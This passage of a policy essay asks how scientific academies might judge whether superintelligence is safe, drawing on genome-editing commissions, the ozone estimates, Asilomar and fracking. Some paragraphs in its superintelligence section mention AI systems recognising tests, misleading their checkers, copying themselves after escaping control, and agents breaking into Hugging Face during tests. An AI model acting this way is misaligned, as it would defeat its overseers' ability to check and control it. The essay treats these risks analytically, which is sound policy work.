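Views of AI scientists do not yet divide strongly along political lines. Walter and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and compared liberals with conservatives. Liberals were more favourable by 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general, but by only 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025, down from 0.48 the year before. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists and 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists. The parties also differ on global warming. In the Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of rising temperatures.

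However, ratings of AI scientists do not measure opinions about AI risk, because one person may distrust the scientists for building something dangerous and another for exaggerating the danger. The ratings also date from February 2025, and politicians have argued about AI a great deal since then, though not neatly along party lines. President Trump opposes more regulation, but Josh Hawley, a fellow Republican, proposed his bill on testing advanced AI with a Democrat.

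Public opinion on scientific questions can quickly divide along party lines. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in October 2020 an endorsement of COVID vaccines by Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised people's intention to get vaccinated by 5.5 percentage points, with no difference between the parties. An endorsement by Trump lowered it by more than nine points and divided people by party. By the following spring, unvaccinated Democrats were much more likely than unvaccinated Republicans to plan on getting the vaccine. An academy would do well to announce its findings on superintelligence before any president does.

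A verdict of "not safe" would probably reduce trust in the academy most among people who want AI developed quickly, including many Trump supporters if he attacked the report. The congressional inquiries and the debarment threat over climate science would already give Republicans who disliked the finding a reason to dismiss it. But Republicans who share Hawley's worries might welcome it.

A verdict of "safe" might lose the trust of more people, spread more evenly across the parties. Americans rate AI scientists lowest on avoiding unintended consequences, and accepting a reassuring report would mean setting that worry aside. Critics would probably question the committee's honesty first and look for its ties to AI companies. If the *Nature* experiment is a guide, the trust gained among people who liked the verdict, whichever it was, would not make up for the trust lost among those who didn't.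 Even a believable "safe" verdict might not produce the strong public buy-in that the *Statement on Superintelligence* also demands, since the climate messages barely affected support for action.

The academy could test these guesses cheaply while its committee was still working. An outside research group could show each of 3,000 people, half from each party, one of three invented summaries. One would call superintelligence safe, one would call it unsafe, and one would cover an unrelated subject. About 500 people from each party would read each version, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, which is less than a third of the fall in *Nature*'s rating for impartiality. The group should ask separately about competence, honesty and neutrality, and afterwards tell participants that the summary was invented. If Republicans doubted the committee's neutrality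 and Democrats its honesty, the academy could add members or publish more about their finances before the report came out, but it should not change the findings to please either party.

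## The 2020 genome editing commission and the weight of academy verdicts abroad

An American survey can't show how an academy's verdict would be received in Brussels or Beijing, and a ban on superintelligence in only one country might not protect anyone for long. Academies have already tried to tell the whole world when heritable genome editing would be safe enough to use. In this technology, scientists change the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, and the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations.

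### A condition that softened

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington on CRISPR, a new tool that made gene editing cheap and fairly precise. The organisers wrote that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has a similar pair of conditions. The organisers also wanted to revisit the question regularly, according to their statement in *On Human Gene Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology).

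Fourteen months later, a National Academies committee of 22 members set softer terms. *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017) lists seven conditions for clinical trials, including the absence of reasonable alternatives, credible data on risks and benefits, and plans to follow the children and their descendants. The committee asked for "ongoing input from the public" but no longer for consensus. It considered heritable editing not ready to try in people, but said caution did not mean prohibition.

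Nobody had written the 2015 condition into law, so the later committee could replace it. The consensus condition for superintelligence could weaken in the same way if it remained only in a public statement and a different panel interpreted it every year or two.

### He Jiankui's use of the 2017 report

In March 2017, a month after the report came out, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, cited it in an ethics proposal for a hospital. According to *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* in MIT Technology Review, he told the reviewers that the US academies had "for the first time" approved the idea of editing embryos to treat serious disease. The academies had no power to approve anything in China, and their committee had written that the technique wasn't ready.

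In November 2018, just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, He announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. He also revealed a second pregnancy. By his own data, the edit had fully worked in only one of the embryos. At the end of 2019 the Chinese authorities announced that a court had found him and his collaborators guilty of forging ethics documents and misleading doctors, and he went to prison for three years.

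He Jiankui claimed to have met the 2017 conditions. Richard Hynes, who had co-chaired the committee, replied that he "broke all the rules", according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for Do-Over for Rules on Creating “CRISPR Babies”*. Hynes was right about the substance, since there are much safer ways to avoid HIV, but phrases such as "reasonable alternatives" and "reliable oversight" left room for argument. The report gave He a respected foreign authority to quote to people who may never have read it. It probably didn't give him the idea, because he had assembled his team in 2016.

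Others could have stopped him. A publicist He had hired counted about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. *The untold story of the circle of trust* (Cohen, 2019) found that they included people who had helped write the 2017 report. Some criticised him sharply to his face, but the public learned of the experiment only after the twins' birth.

The summit's organisers responded to the news by restating the 2017 report's conclusions. MIT Technology Review pointed out that He Jiankui had used the same conclusions to justify his experiment. A conditional finding on superintelligence would carry the same danger. If an academy wrote that developers could build it safely under strict oversight, a company in a country without it could quote the finding and leave out the condition.

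### A second commission

The following month, the heads of the two American academies concerned and of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an editorial asking the world's academies to quickly produce a report on criteria and standards. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, told NPR (2018) that he opposed an outright ban because it "casts this huge dark cloud over the science". In March 2019, however, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others called for a temporary worldwide moratorium.

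The American academies and the Royal Society set up an international commission that May, with Lander among its 18 members. Kay Davies, an Oxford geneticist, and Richard Lifton, president of the Rockefeller University, chaired it. The members came from ten countries: five from the United States, four from Britain, two from China, and one each from Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, South Africa and Sweden. Half therefore came from the two countries whose academies were in charge. Both Chinese members worked at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had co-hosted the 2015 summit but did not help to convene the commission.

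An oversight board approved the commission's task and members. The front matter of the National Academies and Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) lists the heads of the Wellcome Trust and the Rockefeller Foundation on that board, and both organisations helped pay for the study. This seems to have caused little trouble over genome editing, in which neither had an obvious commercial stake. For a study of superintelligence, it would be a serious mistake to let the head of any funder approve the members.

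The commission deliberated from about June 2019 to March 2020, held public meetings in Washington and London, and received 83 responses to a call for evidence, according to the National Academies and Royal Society. It published its report on September 3, 2020.

Under the National Academies and Royal Society's *Statement of Task*, the commission was to develop a framework for assessing clinical uses of heritable editing, "should society conclude such applications are acceptable". The framework had to cover side effects, patient consent, the balance of harms and benefits to the child, and long-term monitoring. The task excluded the questions of whether society should accept edited children at all, unequal access, and religious objections, except where such issues were inseparable from research and medical practice. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee was already working on governance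 and the wider ethical questions.

Some critics thought the commission had done too much, and others thought it had left out what mattered most. Sarah Norcross, director of the charity that publishes BioNews, complained that a third of the recommendations were about governance, which was the WHO's job, and that the criteria for first uses were "far too narrow". Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, called the mandate "flawed from the start" in the center's *Setting Aside Social Concerns and Public Participation, Scientific Committee Maps a Pathway*. She had a point, since a group that spends a year working out how heritable editing could proceed makes it look more acceptable, even if the group says that others must decide whether to allow it.

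### "Not yet, and here is the test"

The commission found that nobody could adequately control the results of editing in human embryos. Scientists could not reliably prevent unwanted changes at the targeted place in the DNA, unwanted changes elsewhere (off-target effects), or mosaicism, in which an edit takes effect in only some of an embryo's cells. The commission therefore recommended that nobody try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had clearly shown that they could make precise changes efficiently and reliably, without undesired ones. It said that "these criteria have not yet been met".

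Before the commission first met, Dzau had asked, "What, specifically, would you need for a green light?" The commission answered with what it called a translational pathway, the steps from laboratory research to a first use in people. This gave researchers something to aim at, which a flat refusal would not have done, without recklessly approving genome editing outright.

Researchers would start with cultured cells, animals, and human embryos that nobody would use for a pregnancy. For a first use, they would have to edit a "significant cohort" of embryos and be able to identify those with the intended change, no other change at the target, no mosaicism, and no more new mutations than unedited embryos. Embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes could be no more common than in ordinary fertility treatment. A country's lawmakers would then have to decide whether to allow the use, and a regulator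 would have to approve each application. Only then could doctors attempt a pregnancy, and they would have to monitor it and follow the child into adulthood.

The commission also sorted possible uses into six categories.

| Category | Use | Could the commission define a pathway? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A serious single-gene disease that all of a couple's children would inherit | Yes |
| B | A serious single-gene disease that some of their children would inherit | For very few couples |
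| C | Less serious single-gene conditions | No |
| D | Diseases influenced by many genes | No |
| E | Enhancement, new traits, or removing a disease from the population | No |
| F | Single-gene conditions that cause infertility | No |

A couple who both have sickle-cell disease would be in category A. Most couples in category B can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so the commission would allow editing only if 25% or fewer of a couple's embryos would be unaffected and at least one round of testing had failed. If both parents carry one copy of a variant and one copy is enough to cause disease, each parent passes on the healthy version half the time. A quarter of their embryos (½ × ½) are then unaffected, so the couple could qualify. If the variant causes disease only in two copies, three quarters of their embryos are unaffected, so they could not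 qualify.

For Category B, doctors would also need a way to identify the affected embryos before editing, or to discard any healthy ones they had edited by mistake. The commission did not want anyone to be born from an edited healthy embryo, because that person would have run the risk of editing for no benefit.

These criteria are much harder to misuse than those of 2017, and He's experiment would have failed all four that the commission set for first uses. HIV infection is not a single-gene disease, and the ordinary CCR5 gene is not a disease-causing variant. None of the embryos had a disease to correct, and the parents had other ways to have a healthy child. But the commission gave few numbers. It did not say how many embryos make a significant cohort, and it considered detailed protocols premature for many parts of its task, although some people who wanted a second report had hoped for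 them.

The National Academies and Royal Society recommended an International Scientific Advisory Panel to review progress regularly, assess whether the laboratory evidence met the requirements, and study the results of any approved uses. A second international body would consider each new class of use. The academies also recommended a way for scientists anywhere to report dangerous or unethical work, which the people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment had lacked.

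### What had come of it by 2026

The panel that the 2020 commission proposed does not seem to exist. WHO's *Human genome editing* (2021) set out a governance framework, and WHO's committee wanted a confidential way to report rogue research. But neither the committee nor the academies could make governments create new institutions. No official body therefore decides whether the commission's test has been met, and the same is true of the test in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

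The academies and their partners held a third summit in London in March 2023. Its organisers concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" because it did not meet the necessary safety standards and most countries had no adequate system to govern it. Academies and summits had given much the same answer in 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2020.

No country has clearly authorised edited pregnancies since the commission reported. A Chinese law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, obviously because of He's experiment rather than the report. South African research guidelines published in 2024 appeared to permit heritable editing, but lawyers disagreed about whether the country's legislation allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. By July 2026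 the practice was illegal in 70 countries, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). Many of those bans are older than the commission, so it deserves only a little of the credit.

The scientific part of the test has lasted better. Hunt describes two recent studies that used base editing, a newer technique that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Both teams found a lower risk of chromosome damage than with ordinary CRISPR, but they still found off-target effects and mosaicism. The technique had improved but still didn't meet the criteria the commission had listed six years earlier. Anyone could use that list to see what was missing without waiting for a new study, which is an advantage when technology moves faster than committees.

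Companies have pursued embryo editing without waiting for a panel to find that the test can be met. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three American startups (Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive) were considering embryo editing for pregnancies in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the new company was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Undark notes that startups could press Congress to change the law or offer the service in a country with looser rules.

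Three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies responded to this new interest in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year international moratorium. The 2017 committee had avoided calling for one partly because, as Sharon Terry recalled, moratoriums "tend to get stuck and never lifted". A fixed term partly meets that worry, but ten years is arbitrary. The commission's test would allow editing as soon as it was reliable and a country wanted it. The two could work together if somebody set up an agreed panel and the moratorium ended early once the panel found that scientists had passed the test.

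### The test applied to superintelligence

A commission on superintelligence could copy much of the 2020 commission's wording. It could recommend that nobody attempt to build a superintelligence until researchers had shown that their control methods kept working as models became more capable, even on models that might recognise when they were being tested. It could then list the evidence required at each stage. The table compares the stages.

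| Genome editing | Superintelligence | How well the step carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Editing cultured cells and animals | Trying control methods on today's models | Fairly well, though nobody knows how far the results extend to much more capable systems |
| Editing human embryos that nobody will implant | Building a superintelligence and keeping it isolated | Badly, because building it is what the ban is meant to prevent |
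| A country decides whether to allow the use | A government decides whether to lift its ban | Badly, because people in other countries would share the risk |
| A regulator approves one application | A regulator approves one training run | Well |
| One pregnancy, with monitoring | One limited use, with monitoring | Perhaps not at all |
| A review before any new class of use | A review before any more capable system | Well, if the previous system stayed under control |

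The second row matters most. Embryologists can study the thing they worry about, a human embryo, and most countries that allow this research require them to stop within 14 days. An edited embryo in a dish can't harm anyone. AI researchers can be equally safe only while they work on something weaker than a superintelligence, and much weaker models have already caused harm during tests, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

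The evidence also has to be much stronger for superintelligence. If a laboratory edited 300 embryos and found no serious error in any of them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator might accept that risk for a couple whose children would otherwise all have a fatal disease. To show that the chance of catastrophe over ten years was below 0.001%, the level that would count as broadly acceptable under the British guidelines, researchers would need to run about 300,000 independent trials on superintelligence itself without a catastrophe.

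Even for genome editing, laboratory work can't remove all the risk. The commission admitted that people would learn the full effects only from human use, and the ethicist Laurie Zoloth told Hunt that there is no way to run a trial "without, well, an actual pregnancy and a child". If the first edit went wrong, it could be a tragedy for that child and their descendants. But the faulty edit would spread only as fast as people have children, and doctors could stop after one case. A superintelligence that escaped control might copy itself within hours, and people might have no chance to apply what they learned.

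Developers could also try to keep the first trial of a superintelligence small by giving it a single task, such as designing a drug, without internet access, and having people check every answer. That would reduce the risk, and a commission should study how much. But a system that can design a drug better than any human could presumably also find a way to mislead the people checking it, whereas a correction to the sickle-cell gene can't later turn into an attempt to make the child taller. The trial would be small only if the controls worked, which is what the trial is supposed to test.

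The commission's categories have the same problem. Because doctors choose which gene to edit, the commission could permit the use with the best balance of benefit and harm and forbid enhancement. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to permit one larger training run at a time. This can show that control methods worked up to the last system tested, but not that they will work on the next one. If the dangerous change came suddenly, the last reassuring result could come just before it.

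The commission's proposal for reporting dangerous work is the one that applies best to AI, and it might be even more useful there than for embryo editing. Embryo editing needs only a small laboratory and, by one estimate that Undark cites, could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre and many staff, any of whom could tell an international body that their employer was breaking a ban. Governments could set up such a body now, because it would not need a finding on whether superintelligence is safe.

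### When other countries listen

He's proposal shows that an academy's report can influence people abroad without any government accepting it. Academies also share reports with one another. The African Academy of Sciences, whose president had served on the commission's oversight board, helped to circulate the 2020 report through *A Consensus Study Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and the Swiss academy, SCNAT, did so through *Heritable human genome editing*. But circulating a report takes little effort, and it did not produce the panel. In *Heritable human genome editing*, written for Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Mills (2020) placed the report alongside two others in the debate "in the English-speaking world", which is a rather limited reach for a commission from ten countries.

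Governments can also decline to act on a verdict from their own academies. In June 2013 the European Academies' Science Advisory Council, a joint body of the EU countries' national academies, found no validated evidence that genetically modified crops did more harm to health or the environment than crops bred in other ways. It wanted the EU to regulate each crop by its traits rather than the technique used to make it. The US academies reached a broadly similar view of safety in 2016.

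The EU at first did the opposite. A 2015 law let governments forbid farmers to grow an approved modified crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without disputing the finding that it was safe, and 17 of the 28 member states soon used the law for their whole territory. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, as European academies had been urging, but the rules for older kinds of modified crop remained strict. The agreement came twelve years after the academies' recommendation and adopted only part of it, and the seed industry had lobbied for the same change.

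Every national academy in the EU had a stake in that council, so the problem was not that the advice was foreign. Many Europeans objected to modified crops because of who would profit or how they wanted farmers to use the land, and a report on safety couldn't resolve those objections. Similarly, a verdict that superintelligence was safe would do little to reassure a government that feared American companies would control it, and a government that feared losing a race to build it might give little weight to a verdict that it was unsafe.

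The June 2005 joint statement on climate change had more signatories and a shorter text. The academies of the G8 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States) signed it with those of Brazil, China and India. They called the science "sufficiently clear to justify nations taking prompt action" and urged governments to find cost-effective ways to cut emissions. The statement was hard to dismiss as a Western view, and the governments of these countries could not easily claim in later climate talks that their own scientists disputed the problem.

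But the eleven academies could agree partly because they asked for little. They set no target and did not say which countries should cut most. The Russian academy could sign even though it had told President Putin a year earlier that the Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions, had no scientific basis. When G8 leaders met that July, they acknowledged that human activity contributed to warming but adopted no new limits. Within about two years, China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter.

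Even this limited agreement was fragile. The Royal Society publicised the statement with a press release that attacked American climate policy and cited earlier work by the US academy. Bruce Alberts, the US academy's president, complained that the release misrepresented that work and had undone much of the careful effort behind the joint statement. Academies that issue a joint verdict on superintelligence should therefore also agree on the press release.

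### Private talks on nuclear weapons

The US academy has worked more quietly with China on arms control. Its Committee on International Security and Arms Control began regular meetings with Soviet scientists in 1981 and with Chinese scientists in 1988. The Chinese participants belonged to a scientists' group under a state-backed peace association and did not represent the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose president the government appoints. Some came from the nuclear weapons programme. These ties made them less independent but more useful, since they understood the weapons and could brief officials.

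The talks produced no verdicts on whether either country's arsenal was safe. One of the few public results was a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in English and Chinese, published in 2008 after twenty years of talks. A shared glossary is useful because negotiators who use the same word for different things may sign a treaty that they later interpret differently. The talks may also have helped train Chinese specialists who advised on the nuclear test ban treaty that China signed in 1996. Because the meetings were private, outsiders can't tell how much difference they made.

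A similar group on AI could begin by defining "superintelligence" and "loss of control". The Future of Life Institute has defined superintelligence in two ways, and a translation could add a third. The group could then work on tests that both sides would trust. This has some precedent. In 1986, under an agreement with a private environmental group, the Soviet academy let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which helped show that each country could monitor the other's tests.

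### One academy or several

A verdict from the US academy alone would be quicker and probably more precise. The academy's committee could name a control method, state the limits of the evidence, and publish dissents without negotiating every sentence with ten foreign institutions. However, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a "safe" finding was meant to let American companies go ahead and an "unsafe" one to slow down Chinese companies.

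A joint verdict would be harder to dismiss as a national manoeuvre, but readers may overestimate how much independent checking took place. If eleven academies sign a text that three people drafted, readers have one analysis with eleven endorsements. Separate studies of the same question would provide more evidence. Suppose each of two academies would wrongly clear a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If half of each academy's mistakes came from a shared cause, such as a company hiding the same test results from both, both would be wrong about 5% of the time.

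The best arrangement is probably for the American and Chinese academies, and at least one from a country without a leading AI company, to run separate studies with the same question, definitions and safety threshold. Each should choose its own members and, where possible, run its own tests. They could then meet to explain any differences before publishing a joint statement, with the separate reports attached. This would be slow, and companies might refuse to show their models to a foreign academy. Outside testers whom all the academies accepted could run the most sensitive tests and give each academy the results.

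Governments that had agreed on a ban should lift it only if all the academies reached a favourable verdict, since a mistake would affect every country. Under this rule, a government could tell its academy to withhold agreement, perhaps to give its own companies time to catch up. To make that harder, an academy that refused should have to publish the evidence, or the gap in the evidence, behind its decision, in enough detail for the other academies to check. If it could not identify a failed or missing test, the governments could reasonably ask it to look again, but they should keep the ban in place while it did.

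## How past academy assessments of new technologies turned out

If governments are to lift a ban only when academies agree that doing so is safe, it matters how often academies have been right about new technologies. Researchers have studied who reads academy reports and who sits on the committees, but nobody seems to have taken a sample of old reports and checked how often their conclusions were right.

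### How to score a report

Judging a report fairly requires knowing what the academy was asked, what it concluded and how firmly, what officials then decided, and what later evidence showed.

To judge a past assessment, we need to know what the committee was asked, how firmly it answered, and what decision followed. A committee shouldn't be faulted for leaving out what its task excluded. The Virginia uranium committee, for example, had to do this. One accident does not refute a committee that called a risk "very low", and a committee that gives a range wide enough to cover almost anything deserves little credit when the answer falls inside it. The decision can also remove the evidence needed to check the assessment. If a government bans a chemical after a warning, the predicted harm may never arrive, and the warning can look like a false alarm in hindsight.

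The cases people remember are also a biased sample, because most of the famous academy reports became famous through a dispute. An opinion piece in The Scientist, *Nescience, not Science, from the Academy*, noted that people treat academy studies as "the benchmark for accuracy and objectivity", then criticised two committees. Neither those two committees nor the five cases below can show how often committees are bad. Even if the five cases were a random sample and all had turned out perfectly, the true error rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

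A proper study of how often academies are wrong would draw perhaps 100 old reports at random, pick out the claims that can be checked, and have outside experts score them. If ten of the reports were seriously wrong, the true rate among all such reports would probably be between 5% and 18%. The study would cost far less than most consensus studies. Until someone does it, the cases are more useful for understanding how academies go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

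### Four estimates of ozone loss

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans and refrigerators because they do not burn and barely react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which leaves the chlorine able to repeat the cycle. According to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, this cycle can destroy about 10,000 ozone molecules for each molecule of chlorine.

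*The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) describes two reports on CFCs that the US academy released on the same day in September 1976, one by a panel on the chemistry and one by its parent committee on the effects. If companies kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate, the ozone layer would eventually shrink by an estimated 7%, with a range of 2% to 20%. The committee thought some regulation was almost certain to be necessary, but that waiting two years for better data would do little harm. It calculated that the wait might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

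Within a month, US agencies began announcing plans to phase out CFCs in most sprays, according to Resources, and a ban followed in 1978. Sprays such as deodorants and hair products accounted for over half of worldwide CFC releases, so the agencies could greatly reduce emissions without restricting CFCs in refrigerators.

The academy revised its estimate three times in the next eight years.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
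|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported the 1979 figure and gave 7.5% for 1976. The last two come from a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

The estimates moved because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates and finding reactions they had overlooked. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in a 1985 international assessment, follows one laboratory's model over the same period. The model predicted an ozone loss of 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979 and 5% in 1981. The 1976 committee's wide range covers every later academy estimate, but the much narrower range of 1984 was out of date within about a year, when updated models gave losses of 5% to 9%.

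All these figures were for total ozone, averaged over the world. In an appendix to the National Academies' 1982 report, the writer complained that researchers had "focused too narrowly" on the total and paid too little attention to changes at particular heights and latitudes. The writer was worried about effects on climate and did not predict what happened next.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone above their station was disappearing every spring. They had found a loss of 40% in October 1984, according to NJIT. None of the academy's four reports had predicted anything like it. One model in the 1985 assessment calculated a loss of 2% to 3% over the poles. Johnston and colleagues had time only to note Farman's paper "with great interest".

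The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of frozen particles, which form clouds in the stratosphere during the Antarctic winter. These reactions turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone once the sun returns. The modellers had tried hard to measure their uncertainty. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, researchers ran a model 100 times with different reaction rates. They discarded two runs that showed extreme losses, partly because those runs also disagreed with measurements of nitrogen compounds. That choice was defensible, but even a thousand more runs would not have found the ozone hole, because they would have changed only the rates of reactions already in the model. Johnston and colleagues put the recognised uncertainty at perhaps as little as a factor of four, and wrote that unknown factors "cannot be quantified".

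The academy was right that CFCs destroy ozone and that governments would have to restrict them, but it did not foresee where or how soon the worst damage would occur. Nobody can check its estimates of eventual ozone loss, because governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs and later to end nearly all production. Its advice that a two-year delay would do little harm now looks weaker, because the calculation left out the Antarctic ozone hole, though it is hard to say by how much. The damage is reversible, and scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

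### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease, and in 1973 they wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences. According to a history by the National Academies, American oversight of the technique began with the academy's response in 1974.

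The academy formed a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, turned these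 recommendations into guidelines for its grant holders. It began to relax them substantially about two years later, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval.

Scientists ran tests after the strict rules were introduced and before they were loosened. In one set, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Half a century later, no epidemic is known to have come from recombinant DNA research.

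This doesn't show that the 1974 committee was wrong, because it had claimed only that nobody knew whether the experiments were dangerous. James Watson, who signed the letter, came to regret it, but finding out was worth delaying most of the work by seven months. Asilomar is easier to criticise. The people who set the conditions there were largely those who wanted to do the experiments, and the organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda.

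By the 1980s the debate was about releasing engineered organisms outdoors. In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found "no evidence that unique hazards exist" in genetic engineering. It advised regulators to judge an organism by its own properties and the place where it would be released, however it had been produced. This was a firm conclusion in the year that American researchers carried out their first authorised outdoor test of engineered bacteria.

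Ecologists were more guarded. *The Planned Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, from 1989, warned that people who know exactly how an organism's genes were changed may still be unable to predict everything it will do in a new environment. According to the National Academies, a fuller academy study that year adopted the 1987 principle, although it dealt mainly with scientific questions, not regulatory policy. The panel called engineered organisms "not inherently dangerous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds*. For tests of some potentially harmful microbes, it recommended adding a "suicide gene" to kill the microbe afterwards.

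The 1987 finding that the method adds no special danger has held up well. It is narrower than it sounds, because a committee could accept it and still think a particular organism too dangerous to release.

### Shale gas in Lancashire

Fracking extracts gas from shale by pumping water, sand and chemicals into the rock under high pressure until it cracks. In spring 2011, fracking by a company called Cuadrilla caused two small earthquakes near Blackpool, of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5, and fracking stopped. The British government's chief scientific adviser asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering what the main risks were and whether they could be managed effectively. The Royal Society (2012) announced the review on March 1, and the resulting report, *Shale gas extraction in the UK* (2012), came out on June 29, according to the government's page for it.

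*Shale gas extraction in the UK* (2012), by the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, concluded that the risks of fracking were manageable "as long as operational best practices are implemented and enforced through regulation". The working group judged that cracks from deep shale were very unlikely to reach drinking water, and that faulty wells and surface spills were more likely to cause pollution. It thought magnitude 3 was a realistic upper limit for earthquakes caused by fracking. An earthquake of that size would be "felt by few people" and do negligible damage, if any. The group did not try to decide whether fracking should go ahead, and it did not assess its effect on the climate.

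The University of Cambridge, the university of the review's chairman, Robert Mair, kept the condition in the headline of its account of the review, *Fracking can be undertaken safely if best practice and effective regulation are enforced*. Mair added that fracking was not "completely risk-free".

To limit earthquakes, the two academies recommended a "traffic light" system, in which operators monitor tremors as they pump, slow down at amber and stop at red. A report for Cuadrilla had suggested stopping at magnitude 1.7. The academies pointed out that the company would not have acted at that threshold before the larger of its two earthquakes. When the government let fracking resume in December 2012, it set the limit at magnitude 0.5.

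Cuadrilla began fracking at a new site nearby in October 2018 and had to stop several times. On August 26, 2019, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so this was about 250 times (10^2.4) the movement at the red-light threshold of magnitude 0.5. Thousands of people felt it, and some reported minor damage to their homes. The government imposed a moratorium that November, after the regulator found that nobody could yet predict how likely or how large such earthquakes would be. Liz Truss's government lifted it in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak's restored it the next month.

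The academies were right on some points. Their estimate of the largest likely earthquake was correct, if only just, and nobody has shown that fracking in Lancashire polluted drinking water. But the largest earthquake happened even though the company was monitoring tremors as advised, under a limit stricter than the one its own consultants had proposed. It came three days after the company had stopped pumping, when a rule for halting work could no longer prevent it.

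The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had noted both relevant weaknesses: earthquakes can follow injection after a delay, and no reliable method detects the smallest faults. But they thought those faults were less likely to cause earthquakes that people would feel, and the fault that slipped in 2019 had apparently not shown up in the company's survey. They also underestimated how many people would feel an earthquake just below magnitude 3. Their errors were modest, mainly overconfidence that good practice would be enough. The report's phrase "can be managed effectively" gave less warning of what happened than its chapter on earthquakes did.

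The academies had little role in checking whether anyone followed their advice. UKOOG, which represents the oil and gas companies, reviewed progress in its 2015 *The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommendations*. When a parliamentary committee asked for evidence that year, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2015) had so little time to reply that they mainly summarised their earlier work. The committee called for a halt to fracking anyway. A later project, listed on the Royal Society's *Shale gas research* page, counted published studies on the subject and did not inspect wells.

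### Engineered crops and nanoparticles

The National Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops is better known for the dispute over its authors' interests than for its findings. The committee reviewed about 900 studies and found no good evidence that food from these crops was riskier to eat than food from conventional ones. It also found that long-term trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions looked similar in the United States, where people had eaten engineered food since the 1990s, and in western Europe, where they had eaten very little.

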